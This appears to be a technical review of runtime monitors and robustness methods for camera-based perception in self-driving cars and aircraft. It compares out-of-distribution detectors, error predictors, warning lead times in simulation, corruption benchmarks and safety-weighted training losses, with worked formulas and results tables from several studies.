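If a monitor recognises a condition but can't find the errors within it, the system can either accept every answer in that condition or reject them all. Let e be the model's error rate there, H the harm from accepting a wrong answer and C the cost of losing a correct one. If rejecting a wrong answer costs nothing, rejecting everything is better when

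e × H > (1 − e) × C

H / C > (1 − e) / e

For the runway network, the right-hand side is 0.23 under heavy noise and 2.8 in medium fog. Rejecting every image with heavy noise is therefore worthwhile even if accepting an error does only a quarter as much harm as losing a correct answer. Rejecting every image in medium fog is worthwhile only if accepting an error does almost three times as much harm as losing a correct answer. An engineer needs the model's error rate in each condition to make this decision, and a membership label doesn't provide it.

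Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate on corrupted images is acceptable because such images are rare. But their image-statistics monitor also rejects many ordinary images. If one image in 100 shows medium fog and the rest are ordinary, then 0.6 percent of all images are foggy ones whose correct answers the monitor rejects, and 14.9 percent are ordinary ones whose correct answers it rejects. With looser cut-offs, the monitor would reject fewer correct answers on ordinary images and might still catch heavy noise, but the published results don't cover this. The researchers conclude that their monitors reduce availability too much for use in a safety-critical system.

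*Monitor and Recover* (2025) objects more broadly that systems which decline to act when they detect a shift become too conservative to be practical. It recommends monitoring safety properties directly and turning shifted data back into something the system can use.

### Monitoring the operational design domain

The operating-conditions monitor is mainly meant to keep the aircraft within the conditions for which the system was designed and tested. It looks weak when judged by the errors it catches, because the network was right on 78 percent of the images the monitor rejected and 80 percent of those it accepted. But the researchers had removed 36 percent of the original training images because they fell outside the permitted positions and attitudes. The network therefore learned nothing from such views, and good results on them in one test set are a weak reason to rely on it there.

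A rule about position is also easy to check, because engineers can read it and test it at its limits. If the position comes from satellite navigation, a dirty lens can't disable the monitor.

Regulation gives manufacturers another reason to track operating conditions. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe each system's operational design domain, including road types, weather, lighting and traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A car can't stay within limits on weather and lighting unless something on board measures those conditions.

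Image statistics can reveal a dark or washed-out scene that no other sensor reports. The runway monitor's four measurements follow work on air taxis by Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. The earlier *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023) monitored these operating limits during flight tests and reported that this can support both performance and safety.

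Written limits may still not match the conditions in which the model works. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* instead defines the domain as the conditions in which using the model doesn't endanger the system. Its monitors learn to predict, from a series of observations, when the system is about to leave that domain. This domain depends on the model's behaviour, so engineers would have to retrain the monitors after updating the model, whereas a written limit on roll angle can stay the same.

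### Can a classifier's own features reveal unfamiliar objects?

Fog and noise change measurable properties of the whole image, but a new kind of object may not. To detect such objects, many detectors use the classifier's own features or confidence. Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of a 2025 position paper, that this approach is mistaken in principle. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that distinguish cats from dogs. Its training doesn't require features that distinguish both from aeroplanes, so it may confidently classify an aeroplane as a dog.

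Their network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which could barely distinguish dogs from cats, is a small example. To see how far the problem extends, they gave a detector an unrealistic advantage by training a linear classifier on labeled features from both ImageNet and an "out" dataset, then testing it on new images from the same two sources. The classifier still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from the novel objects in ImageNet-OOD, and its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect even with the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data.

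Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call this remaining error irreducible, because a detector with a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one can't. But their linear detector had labeled examples of unfamiliar objects, which a real detector lacks.

Those examples matter because most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of unfamiliar object. When the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given "out" dataset from familiar data, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognising textures and unfamiliar plants and animals. An engineer would therefore have to know which unfamiliar objects to expect before choosing the directions.

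Confidence scores have a different weakness, which is that they can be low on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier may reasonably spread its confidence across several labels. The scores separated these familiar photographs from novel objects with an AUROC of only about 60 percent. This is a smaller problem for predicting errors than for detecting OOD inputs, because a monitor may be right to reject a photograph when no label scores clearly highest.

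The researchers also tested several proposed remedies. Training the network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers improved detection of most novel classes but lowered accuracy on shifted images of familiar categories by more than 10 percent. Another remedy was to add an "other" category. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", classified bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.

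A third possibility is to model the training data directly and flag improbable inputs. Li and colleagues show with a simple example why this can fail. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 86 percent. A badly wrong model whose mean lies far below 0 simply flags larger numbers, and its AUROC is 92 percent. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are proportional to

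p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator.

### Evidence for and against the argument

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a theoretical reason to expect such failures when all the training images are of one kind. If every image is a tissue slide, knowing that an image is a slide doesn't help predict its label. They prove that a classifier that keeps only the information it needs to predict labels will discard this fact. Real networks don't discard information so thoroughly, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't directly measure how much is lost.

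They tested detectors on narrow image collections, such as satellite photographs, tissue slides and playing cards. The unfamiliar images either belonged to new classes from the same collection or were a different kind of image. The table gives average AUROC over ten datasets. "Pretrained" means the features come from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that the researchers left unchanged.

| Detector | New classes | Different kind of image |
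|---|---|---|
| Softmax from the classifier | 78.3 | 87.4 |
| Nearest neighbour, classifier's features | 76.1 | 91.1 |
| Nearest neighbour, pretrained features | 65.1 | 99.6 |
| Pretrained filter, then classifier's features | 75.8 | 99.2 |

The pretrained features detected different kinds of images almost perfectly but detected new classes poorly. Using the two sets of features one after the other kept most of the advantages of both. A hospital could use the pretrained filter to stop a chest X-ray from reaching a tissue classifier, but it would still need a better way to detect an unfamiliar disease.

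*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds directly to the position paper and describes its own finding as complementary. In one benchmark, the "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data, and correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6 to 91.1 percent. Some apparent detection failures are therefore errors in the test. However, the study also found a gap between ordinary detectors and one trained with examples of the unfamiliar data.

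Other researchers are more optimistic about the classifier's outputs. A photograph of an Afghan hound usually also gets fairly high scores for other breeds of dog, but an unfamiliar image that the classifier mistakes for a hound may not. Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Shadows*, analysed a simplified model in which unfamiliar images share features with one category but not the features that related categories have in common. In this model, the classifier on average ranks the remaining categories in the reverse of their usual order. Because noise may hide this signal, the researchers trained a second network to strengthen it.

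With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this training cut the share of similar-looking novel images that the detector missed from 61 to 30 percent. With a harder dataset, a 200-category version of ImageNet, the share fell only from 55 to 52 percent. The CIFAR-10 result shows that a classifier's outputs can carry more information about unfamiliar objects than the position paper's examples suggest. However, the method gets little information from a classifier with only three categories, because there are only two others to rank.

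### Choosing a monitor

For mistakes on familiar scenes, an error predictor should be the first choice, provided it does better than random rejection on the model in question. An input-based detector is a better safeguard against a failing camera or severe weather, because an error predictor may fail along with the model. If the system has stated limits on position, speed or road type, these should be checked directly using the relevant sensors. For images of an entirely unfamiliar kind, a separate pretrained network seems most promising.

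None of these reliably catches a new kind of object in an otherwise ordinary scene, because the classifier may misclassify it with high confidence. Where such an object could cause serious harm, engineers need a second source of information, such as radar, which can detect an obstacle without classifying it.

An error predictor should also check the inputs that an OOD detector accepts as familiar. In *VLA-Scope*, an OOD detector passed only the attempts that looked unfamiliar to a failure predictor. Of 1,400 attempts in changed surroundings, it judged 216 to be familiar, and 45 of those failed without receiving a risk score.

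## Can a monitor give warning in time to prevent a crash?

In simulation, a monitor can give warning in time to prevent some crashes. In one test, braking on a monitor's alarms cut a driving system's collision rate from 64 to 24 percent, though every scene in the test was dangerous. Most studies of early warning only check whether an alarm came before the crash, without letting the alarm affect the car.

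These studies follow whole drives, so the timing of an alarm matters as well as whether it is correct. An alarm half a second before a crash usually leaves no time to stop, while an alarm two minutes before is probably unrelated to the crash.

### When does an alarm count as a warning?

An alarm's lead time is the time from the alarm to the crash that would happen if nobody acted. The lead time a car needs depends on its speed and its fallback action. For a stationary obstacle, it follows from Kaul and colleagues' braking formula. With a lead time of L, the obstacle is v·L away when the alarm sounds, so a car with speed v, reaction time t and braking a stops in time if

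L ≥ t + v / (2a)

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs a warning at least 1.5 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h, or 3.3 seconds at 130 km/h. If a human driver must respond and takes 2 seconds, these figures rise to 3.2 and 5.0 seconds. When another vehicle is driving straight at the car, stopping may not prevent the crash.

To score a monitor, an experimenter chooses a warning window, the period before a crash in which an alarm counts as correct. Alarms during ordinary driving are false alarms. Counting these per drive or per hour, rather than as a percentage of frames, shows how often they would interrupt the car.

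The choice of window can reverse the result. Suppose a monitor raises one alarm, 5.5 seconds before a crash. If the window is the last 3 seconds, the monitor has missed the crash and raised a false alarm. If the window runs from 7 to 4 seconds before the crash, the monitor has caught it with no false alarm. An alarm 1.5 seconds before the crash would be a success under the first window and a miss under the second.

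### Bad weather on a test track

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested an early monitor called SelfOracle on simulated cars that steer by camera. Its best versions are OOD detectors that use an autoencoder, as Borg and colleagues' braking system does, but the researchers scored them on how well they predicted that the car would crash or leave the road.

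Researchers tested SelfOracle, a failure predictor, on images recorded in 72 simulations of two laps each. Each of three steering networks drove each of three tracks once in normal sunshine and seven times in changed conditions, such as night, rain, snow or fog. The researchers ran SelfOracle after the drives, so its alarms never affected the car. An alarm counted as correct if it fell in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure, to leave time for a recovery.

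They fitted a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors from normal driving only, and set the threshold at the value that 5 or 1 percent of those errors should exceed. The table gives the results for the best autoencoder.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures caught | False-alarm rate, normal conditions | False-alarm rate, changed conditions | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
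| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77 percent with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent in normal conditions, but its results table gives 4.6 percent. At that setting, the monitor raised 1,027 false alarms in the changed conditions. The recordings from those conditions contain 656,160 frames at 10 to 12 frames a second, or about 17 hours, which works out to roughly one false alarm a minute.

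A version of SelfOracle that predicts each image from the previous ones had almost the same AUROC as the best autoencoder (91.5 percent against 92.4), but at the 5 percent setting it caught only 10 percent of the failures.

Stocco and Calzana report that SelfOracle could predict failures up to six seconds ahead, because its scores barely worsened when they moved the window earlier. They advise caution about this result. The simulator gradually strengthened and weakened the bad weather over 60-second cycles, so images taken well before a crash already looked unusual. An early alarm may have been a response to the weather, whether or not the car was about to leave the road.

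### Disagreement between networks

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares monitors that measure a steering network's uncertainty with SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, which uses maps of the image regions that influence the network. One uncertainty monitor uses a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained from different random starting points, and takes the variance of their steering angles as its alarm score. Another uses the variation in a single network's outputs under Monte Carlo dropout.

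The test used recorded drives from the same simulator, so these monitors also only made predictions. The drives included 265 failures, some in bad weather and others in ordinary sunshine, where a deliberately faulty steering network left the road. The researchers checked for alarms at three times before each failure, one second apart. The table averages the results over the kinds of failure.

| Monitor | Caught 1 s before | Caught 2 s before | Caught 3 s before | Share of alarms that were right |
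|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 100% | 98% | 88% | 79% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |

All five monitors score well one second before the failure, but that is probably too late to act. By the formula above, even an automatic response needs 1.4 seconds at 30 mph, the speed of these cars. Three seconds ahead, SelfOracle caught 89 percent of failures in extreme weather but only 41 percent of those caused by faulty networks. This weakness is expected in an OOD detector, because a sunny road is familiar even when the car is steering badly. The ensemble of 50 caught 100 percent of the weather failures and 81 percent of the network failures.

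These figures probably overstate how well all the monitors perform, because the researchers reported each one at the threshold that gave it the best results. The precision figures are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes counting false alarms on normal drives but elsewhere attributes low precision to measuring it in anomalous conditions.

### Cut-ins and intersections

Both of these studies used cars that only had to stay on a track. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested monitors in traffic, using Baidu's Apollo driving software in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, vehicles cut in front of the car on a highway, and in the other, vehicles turn or cross in front of it at an intersection. The car was in a collision in 25 of the 100 highway test drives and 92 of the 177 intersection test drives.

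EvoEye's monitor reads the last ten frames of output from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules and estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. The researchers compared it with SelfOracle and two rule-based monitors, one using the time to collision at current speeds and the other, called RSS, using minimum safe distances. They set each monitor's threshold to flag about 5 percent of safe frames, then measured how many of the frames in the three seconds before a collision each one flagged, as a share of the total.

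| Monitor | Cut-ins | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 22% |
| RSS | 32% | 27% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 53% |
| EvoEye's monitor | 47% | 76% |

The comparison on cut-ins reverses if we count collisions instead of frames. When one flagged frame in the last three seconds counted as a warning, SelfOracle caught 97 percent of the collisions and EvoEye's monitor caught 81 percent. When a warning required ten flagged frames in a row, SelfOracle caught 12 percent and EvoEye's monitor caught 35 percent.

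A random monitor shows why the one-frame rule is misleading. The last three seconds before a highway collision contain about 59 frames. A monitor that flags 5 percent of frames at random, independently of each other, would flag at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

SelfOracle's 97 percent is therefore hardly better than chance. The random monitor would also flag about 27 frames in a safe highway drive lasting less than half a minute. It would almost never flag ten frames in a row, as the stricter rule requires, so it gets no credit under that rule. Waiting for ten frames reduces the lead time by about half a second.

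When an alarm required three flagged frames in a row, EvoEye's monitor warned of cut-in collisions an average of 2.3 seconds ahead, compared with 1.1 seconds for SelfOracle. These averages cover only the collisions each monitor caught. By the formula above, 2.3 seconds is enough to brake from a closing speed of about 87 km/h, and 1.1 seconds from about 35 km/h. But Cheng and colleagues did not connect the alarms to Apollo's brakes, so this study also tested only prediction. They took the three-second horizon from research on tightening seat belts before a crash, and note that it may not leave enough time to avoid one.

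EvoEye also searches for simulated scenes in which the monitor makes mistakes, then retrains the monitor on them. This raised the share of unsafe frames flagged from 47 to 54 percent on cut-ins and from 76 to 78 percent at the intersection. Retraining on randomly chosen scenes raised the cut-in figure to 51 percent, so more than half of the cut-in gain may have come from having more data.

### Braking when the alarm sounds

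In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) let a monitor's alarms change what the car did. They monitored UniAD, a system of neural networks that turns camera images into a planned path. Their monitor, RiskMonitor, is a small network trained to predict whether that path will bring the car within a metre of another road user. One version reads only UniAD's internal features. The other, called the geometry version here, also reads where UniAD expects other road users to be relative to the planned path. They compared RiskMonitor with a simple rule that raises an alarm when UniAD's own predictions show the car overlapping with another road user.

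The experiment used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates camera views from recordings of real streets and creates dangerous encounters with another road user, who is stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side. Each system drove through each of 20 scenes 50 times. At the first alarm, the car braked to a standstill and stayed there. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

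| Encounter | No monitor | Overlap rule | RiskMonitor, features only | RiskMonitor, with geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Oncoming | 85.2 | 81.6 | 43.6 | 55.6 |
| Side | 70.0 | 16.8 | 30.0 | 14.8 |
| Average | 63.9 | 33.3 | 26.5 | 23.7 |

The alarms clearly changed the outcome, and ranking the monitors by collisions gives a different order from an offline test. As a classifier of dangerous plans in the same simulator, the features-only version had an AUROC of 78 percent and the overlap rule 80 percent, a difference too small to be reliable. Yet braking on the features-only alarms left fewer collisions, mainly because it prevented many more with oncoming vehicles. It also prevented more of these than the geometry version, which had an AUROC of 87 percent. One possible reason is that the features-only version had a higher false-alarm rate on most of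 the data used to set the thresholds, so it may have braked earlier.

The study doesn't compare the monitor with a car that brakes at random times. Most unmonitored runs ended in a collision, so many early stops would have helped whether or not the alarm had detected the danger. Unnecessary braking also had no penalty in this test, whereas in Guérin and colleagues' pedestrian trial it prevented most of the car's driving. On the data used to set the thresholds, the geometry version flagged between 6 and 20 percent of safe planning steps, and a car that stopped that often would be unusable on an ordinary road.

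### How rare danger changes the result

Xiong and colleagues trained and scored the simulator monitors on a separate set of 2,439 runs, which they balanced so that 50.4 percent of the 28,025 samples were dangerous. When the geometry version caught half of the dangerous samples, 95 percent of its alarms were right. This implies that it flagged about 2.7 percent of the safe samples. The earlier formula for rare events then gives the share of alarms that would be right if danger were rarer:

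| Dangerous samples | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50.4% | 95% |
| 8.1% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The middle row matches the share of dangerous plans that UniAD made on nuScenes, the recordings of real driving. The researchers measured 63 percent there, close to the calculated figure.

They also counted false alarms per minute on nuScenes. Consecutive alarms counted as one event, which was false if no dangerous plan occurred during it or in the next three seconds. Consecutive dangerous plans counted as one episode, which was caught if there was an alarm at any time from three seconds before it began until it ended. The geometry version caught 53 percent of UniAD's dangerous episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 84 percent with one every 30 seconds. The researchers say the test set, which has only 50 minutes of driving, is too short to measure a rate such as one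 false alarm an hour.

Some dangers are hard for RiskMonitor to detect because UniAD has missed the object involved. With a threshold that flagged 10 percent of safe samples, the geometry version caught 79 percent of the dangerous plans involving objects UniAD had detected, but only 18 percent of those involving objects it had missed.

Uncertainty measures did much worse here than in the study by Grewal and colleagues. Variation under dropout had an AUROC of 64 percent on nuScenes and 50 percent in NeuroNCAP, which is no better than guessing. Disagreement between five versions of UniAD about where the car should end up had an AUROC of only 60 percent on nuScenes. The kind of failure may explain the difference. A steering network with high uncertainty is likely to leave the road, but a planner can have high uncertainty about which of two safe paths to take, or low uncertainty about a path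 that leads to a crash. Counting how many of the five versions predicted an overlap, rather than measuring their disagreement, raised the AUROC to 82 percent.

### When the score follows the clock

A monitor can appear to detect danger merely because its score rises during every run. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) found this in *OOD-RL-Bench* when they tested monitors on a simulated lunar lander controlled by a network trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and any disturbance, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine, began at step 166. The usual comparison treats scores before that step as normal and scores after it as anomalous.

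A detector that outputs only the number of the current step would have an AUROC of 100 percent, even though it uses no information about the lander. This is because every score after step 166 is higher than every score before it.

One real detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had a milder version of this fault. Its AUROC averaged 90 percent over nine kinds of disturbance, but it was still 81 percent on undisturbed runs whose steps were labeled as if something had gone wrong at step 166.

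Their solution is to pair each disturbed run with an undisturbed one from the same starting conditions, and compare scores only at the same step. The step-counting detector would then get 50 percent, because its two scores are always equal. The real detector fell from 90 to 54 percent, while the best detector, which checks whether the lander moves as a learned model predicts, fell only from 94 to 87 percent.

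The detector with the highest AUROC was the slowest to raise an alarm. It took an average of 272 steps after the disturbance began, out of a possible 334, because its threshold was the highest score it had given to a set of normal data. The second-best detector had an AUROC of 84 percent and took 49 steps. A test of early warning therefore has to measure delay at the threshold the system will use.

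The benchmark uses membership labels, since every step after the disturbance begins counts as anomalous, whether or not the lander is in trouble.

Driving tests can have the same timing problem. Apollo's runs in the EvoEye study stop at the collision, so the unsafe frames always come last. A score that rose steadily through every drive would do better than chance on those runs. Comparing each run with a safe drive at the same time points would show how much of a monitor's result comes from timing.

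### From simulators to roads

A recording of real driving can't show whether braking would have prevented a crash, because the recorded car never responds to the alarm. A simulator can show this, but only with artificial images and traffic. Xiong and colleagues used both and got similar AUROCs for the geometry version, 90 percent on real recordings and 87 percent in the NeuroNCAP simulator. This suggests the method works on both kinds of image. They trained a separate monitor for each setting, so the results don't show that a monitor trained in a simulator would work on a road.

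Xiong and colleagues expect monitors to do worse in new places because UniAD's internal features vary greatly even between recordings of different streets. All their results come from scenes the monitors had not seen in training, but the braking test used only 14 underlying street scenes.

Cheng and colleagues made their test more realistic by running Apollo's full software on simulated sensor data. Many earlier tests gave the planner the true positions of other vehicles, which hid perception errors. But they warn that real sensors, vehicles and drivers behave differently from simulated ones, which could change the signals their monitor uses and make its predictions less accurate.

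An alarm threshold set in some conditions may not work in others. On three simulated tracks, SelfOracle's false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5 percent in the weather used to set its threshold, but more than doubled in other weather. Real roads vary much more, so engineers would have to measure the false-alarm rate again in each kind of condition where they intended to use the monitor.

The braking result is the hardest to apply to ordinary traffic. Every NeuroNCAP scene is dangerous, so the test can't show how often the car would stop unnecessarily or how smoothly it would drive. Xiong and colleagues call the braking policy a proof of concept and suggest braking more gently when the monitor's confidence is lower. This might make false alarms less disruptive, but the monitor would have to warn earlier when the danger is real.

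## Do robustness methods reduce dangerous failures or only raise average accuracy?

Some robustness methods probably do reduce dangerous failures, but the usual robustness score can't show this because it averages results across near and distant objects and across mild and severe conditions. Robustness methods are meant to prevent the perception model's errors, whereas a runtime monitor catches errors after the model has made them. Engineers may add blurred or dark images to the training data, build on a large pretrained network, or make dangerous errors count for more during training.

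### Average accuracy under corruption

Experimenters usually measure robustness by adding artificial fog, noise, blur or other corruptions to test images at several strengths and averaging the model's accuracy over all of them. Many then divide by its accuracy on the original images, to show how much accuracy it keeps. For one type of corruption, the score in *MSC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for driving systems with several sensors, is

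resilience = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃) / (3 × A₀)

where A₁ to A₃ are the accuracies at three strengths and A₀ is the accuracy on clean data. The overall score is the average over all types of corruption.

This average can rise while a model misses more people close to the car. Suppose engineers retrain a pedestrian detector, then test the old and new versions on 1,000 people in fog and 1,000 at night:

| Condition | Distance | People | Found by old version | Found by new version |
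|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | within 20 m | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Fog | farther away | 900 | 605 | 755 |
| Night | within 20 m | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Night | farther away | 900 | 410 | 410 |

The new version finds 85 percent of people in fog, up from 70 percent with the old version, and 49 percent at night, down from 50 percent, so the average rises from 60 to 67 percent. If both versions find 80 percent of people in clear weather, the share of clear-weather accuracy kept rises from 0.75 to 0.84. But the new version misses 25 of the 200 people within 20 metres, up from 15 with the old version.

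Real tests show similar conflicts between scores. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five networks on clear daytime street scenes and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. Two of them compare as follows:

| | YOLO11m | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, clear weather | 0.682 | 0.559 |
| Average precision, four bad conditions | 0.509 | 0.450 |
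| Share of accuracy kept | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| People found in fog | 45% | 53% |
| People found in rain | 42% | 48% |
| People found in snow | 47% | 56% |
| People found at night | 36% | 39% |

YOLO11m is more accurate in bad conditions, but Faster R-CNN keeps a larger share of its accuracy and finds more people in all four of those conditions. Faster R-CNN also produces many more false detections. At night, its published precision and recall imply about 323 correct detections and 706 false ones, compared with about 300 and 106 for YOLO11m. YOLO11m might find as many people with fewer false detections if its confidence threshold were lower, so the table doesn't show which network is safer.

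The average precision also gives each object category equal weight. The night images contain 829 people and 22 trucks, so finding one more truck can affect the score as much as finding dozens more people.

### Which changes make a driving network fail?

Mallak and Maalouf (2026) argue in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* that a single robustness score hides the cause of failures. They tested networks that steer a car directly from camera images, in a simulator that generates views from recordings of real drives. They varied five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals.

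Each setting had 100 episodes in familiar conditions and 100 in changed ones, with the same routes and random seeds for every network. An episode lasts 200 steps at 30 steps a second, or just under seven seconds. It counts as a success unless something ends it early, such as the car leaving the road.

The table shows the average percentage of successful driving for networks trained on rural summer days, by how many factors had changed.

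| Network | No change | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Vision transformer | 100 | 63 | 56 | 49 |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 61 | 61 | 46 | 37 |
| Vision transformer with BLIP-2 features | 100 | 89 | 88 | 90 |

Pretrained features helped most. The best came from BLIP-2, a large network trained on images and text, but two other pretrained networks, CLIP and DINO, helped nearly as much. BLIP-2 took almost 2.4 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 33 metres, while DINO took about 40 milliseconds. The transformer performed worse with 16 frames than with one.

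BLIP-2's 89 percent average with one change obscures a weak result in one of the five settings. It scored between 92 and 98 percent in four of them, but 61 percent on city streets on a summer day. The average is slightly higher with three changes than with two because the groups contain different settings, so it doesn't mean that a third change makes driving easier.

The effects of changes in conditions don't simply add up. Success fell by an average of 31 percent from country to city, and by the same amount from day to night, but by only 29 percent when both changed. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make edges easier to see. For a network trained on spring days, success fell by 81 percent on summer nights.

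Training on 14 recorded drives instead of 5 also raised the plain transformer's average success rate in changed conditions, from 52.4 to 57.2 percent. The paper's summary gives a gain of 11.8 points, but that comparison also changes the season of the training drives. Adding night drives to the BLIP-2 version's training data raised its success rate on city streets by day from 61 to 70 percent. Its success rate on rural nights with animals fell from 86 to 81 percent, though with 100 episodes, a difference that small could be chance.

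These results identify conditions in which a network is unreliable, which is more useful to an engineer than one overall score. They don't show how dangerous its failures are, because the success rate doesn't distinguish a collision from a harmless departure from the road.

### Training on corrupted data

Training on corrupted images is the most direct way to prepare a model for bad conditions, but the benefit may not extend to real-world conditions. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three networks for finding missing people in drone photographs. They set each network's confidence threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, because a rescue team can't retune it during a search.

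On one of their two datasets, simulated rain reduced the networks' recall by at most 11 percent. When the researchers darkened the images to about 4.5 percent of the original light, which they compare to dim dusk, all three networks found nobody on either dataset. Averaging the results for rain and darkness would hide this failure. The rescue team might not notice it either, since an image with no detections looks the same whether or not someone is there.

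Further training on less severely darkened images raised recall at the darkest level by 6 to 19 percentage points. It also made the networks worse in some other conditions, by amounts that varied between networks. The benefit didn't carry over to 300 real night photographs, in which only 2 of 759 people had been detected in the original test.

Training on altered images can also help some objects at the expense of others. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) examines ImageNet categories on which strong augmentation lowers accuracy. Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks for laser scanners with a corrupted copy of every training scan. Across two datasets, two networks and three kinds of object, average precision under corruption rose by a mean of 4.03 points.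 We can't tell from this mean whether every kind of object benefited, or how the training data alone affected precision, because the researchers also made the networks smaller.

### Giving dangerous errors more weight in training

A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. If some errors add more to the loss, training does more to reduce them.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, did this for the boxes that a network draws around objects in three dimensions. They consider a box safe if it covers the whole object as seen from the car and isn't farther away than the object. Their loss adds a term for the share of the true box that the predicted box leaves uncovered:

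loss = 0.2 × (1 − covered share) + 0.8 × accuracy loss

Without the accuracy term, a network could satisfy the safety requirement by putting every box right in front of the car, which would then never move. In tests on a small part of nuScenes, the network had a much higher safety score than with the ordinary loss and about the same accuracy. The researchers left open whether this would make a whole vehicle safer.

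The covered share doesn't depend on which end of an object is uncovered. Suppose a truck occupies the road from 20 to 30 metres ahead. One predicted box runs from 18 to 28 metres and another from 22 to 32. Both cover 80 percent of the truck, but the second could make the car brake too late. In a successor, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give each point of the true box a weight of

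(distance to the box's centre / distance to the point)^α

so that covering the near end counts for more. Ignoring the truck's width, both boxes have an ordinary IoU of 0.67. With α = 2, the weighted version is 0.72 for the nearer box and 0.61 for the farther one.

They added this measure to the training of SparseDrive, a system that detects objects and plans a path in one network. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

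| | Ordinary loss | With α = 2 | With α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall detection score | 52.43 | 51.68 | 51.46 |
| Weighted IoU | 42.46 | 43.15 | 43.25 |
| Collision rate of planned paths | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |

The collision rate fell by 30 percent while the ordinary detection score got slightly worse, so an engineer who chose by that score would have picked the version with the most collisions. But these collision rates come from recorded drives in nuScenes, where other road users can't react to the car, and they are so low that a few scenes may account for much of the difference.

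Training for safety can also improve accuracy. When Liao and colleagues gave two camera-based detectors the same amount of extra training with each loss, the weighted loss improved both accuracy and safety scores. The combined safety score for one detector, PGD, rose from 64.2 to 65.4. This gain is small, but it is more meaningful because the score had a correlation of 0.93 with the collision rate in earlier closed-loop simulations, compared with 0.70 for average precision.

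A better box is no help if the network misses the person altogether. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, therefore increased the loss for pedestrians in danger. Their starting point was a common loss that gives little weight to objects the network already recognises easily:

loss = −c(1 − p)^(2 − κ) ln p

Here p is the network's confidence that it sees a pedestrian, c is a constant, and κ is a danger weight between 0 and 1, based on distance and how soon a collision could happen. With p at 0.5, raising κ from 0 to 1 doubles the loss.

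A pedestrian counted as critical if a collision was possible within 1.7 seconds and the person was within 20 metres. Recall of critical pedestrians rose from 88.1 to 90.6 percent with one network and from 91.8 to 95.0 percent with another, while average precision fell by 0.2 points or less. This kind of improvement would not show up in an average, but the test contained only 159 critical pedestrians, so the first network detected about four more of them and the second about five more.

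For the second network, increasing the loss for all pedestrians in the same way lowered critical recall to 83.0 percent, which suggests that the targeting mattered. But for the first network, the untargeted version detected only about one fewer person than the targeted version.

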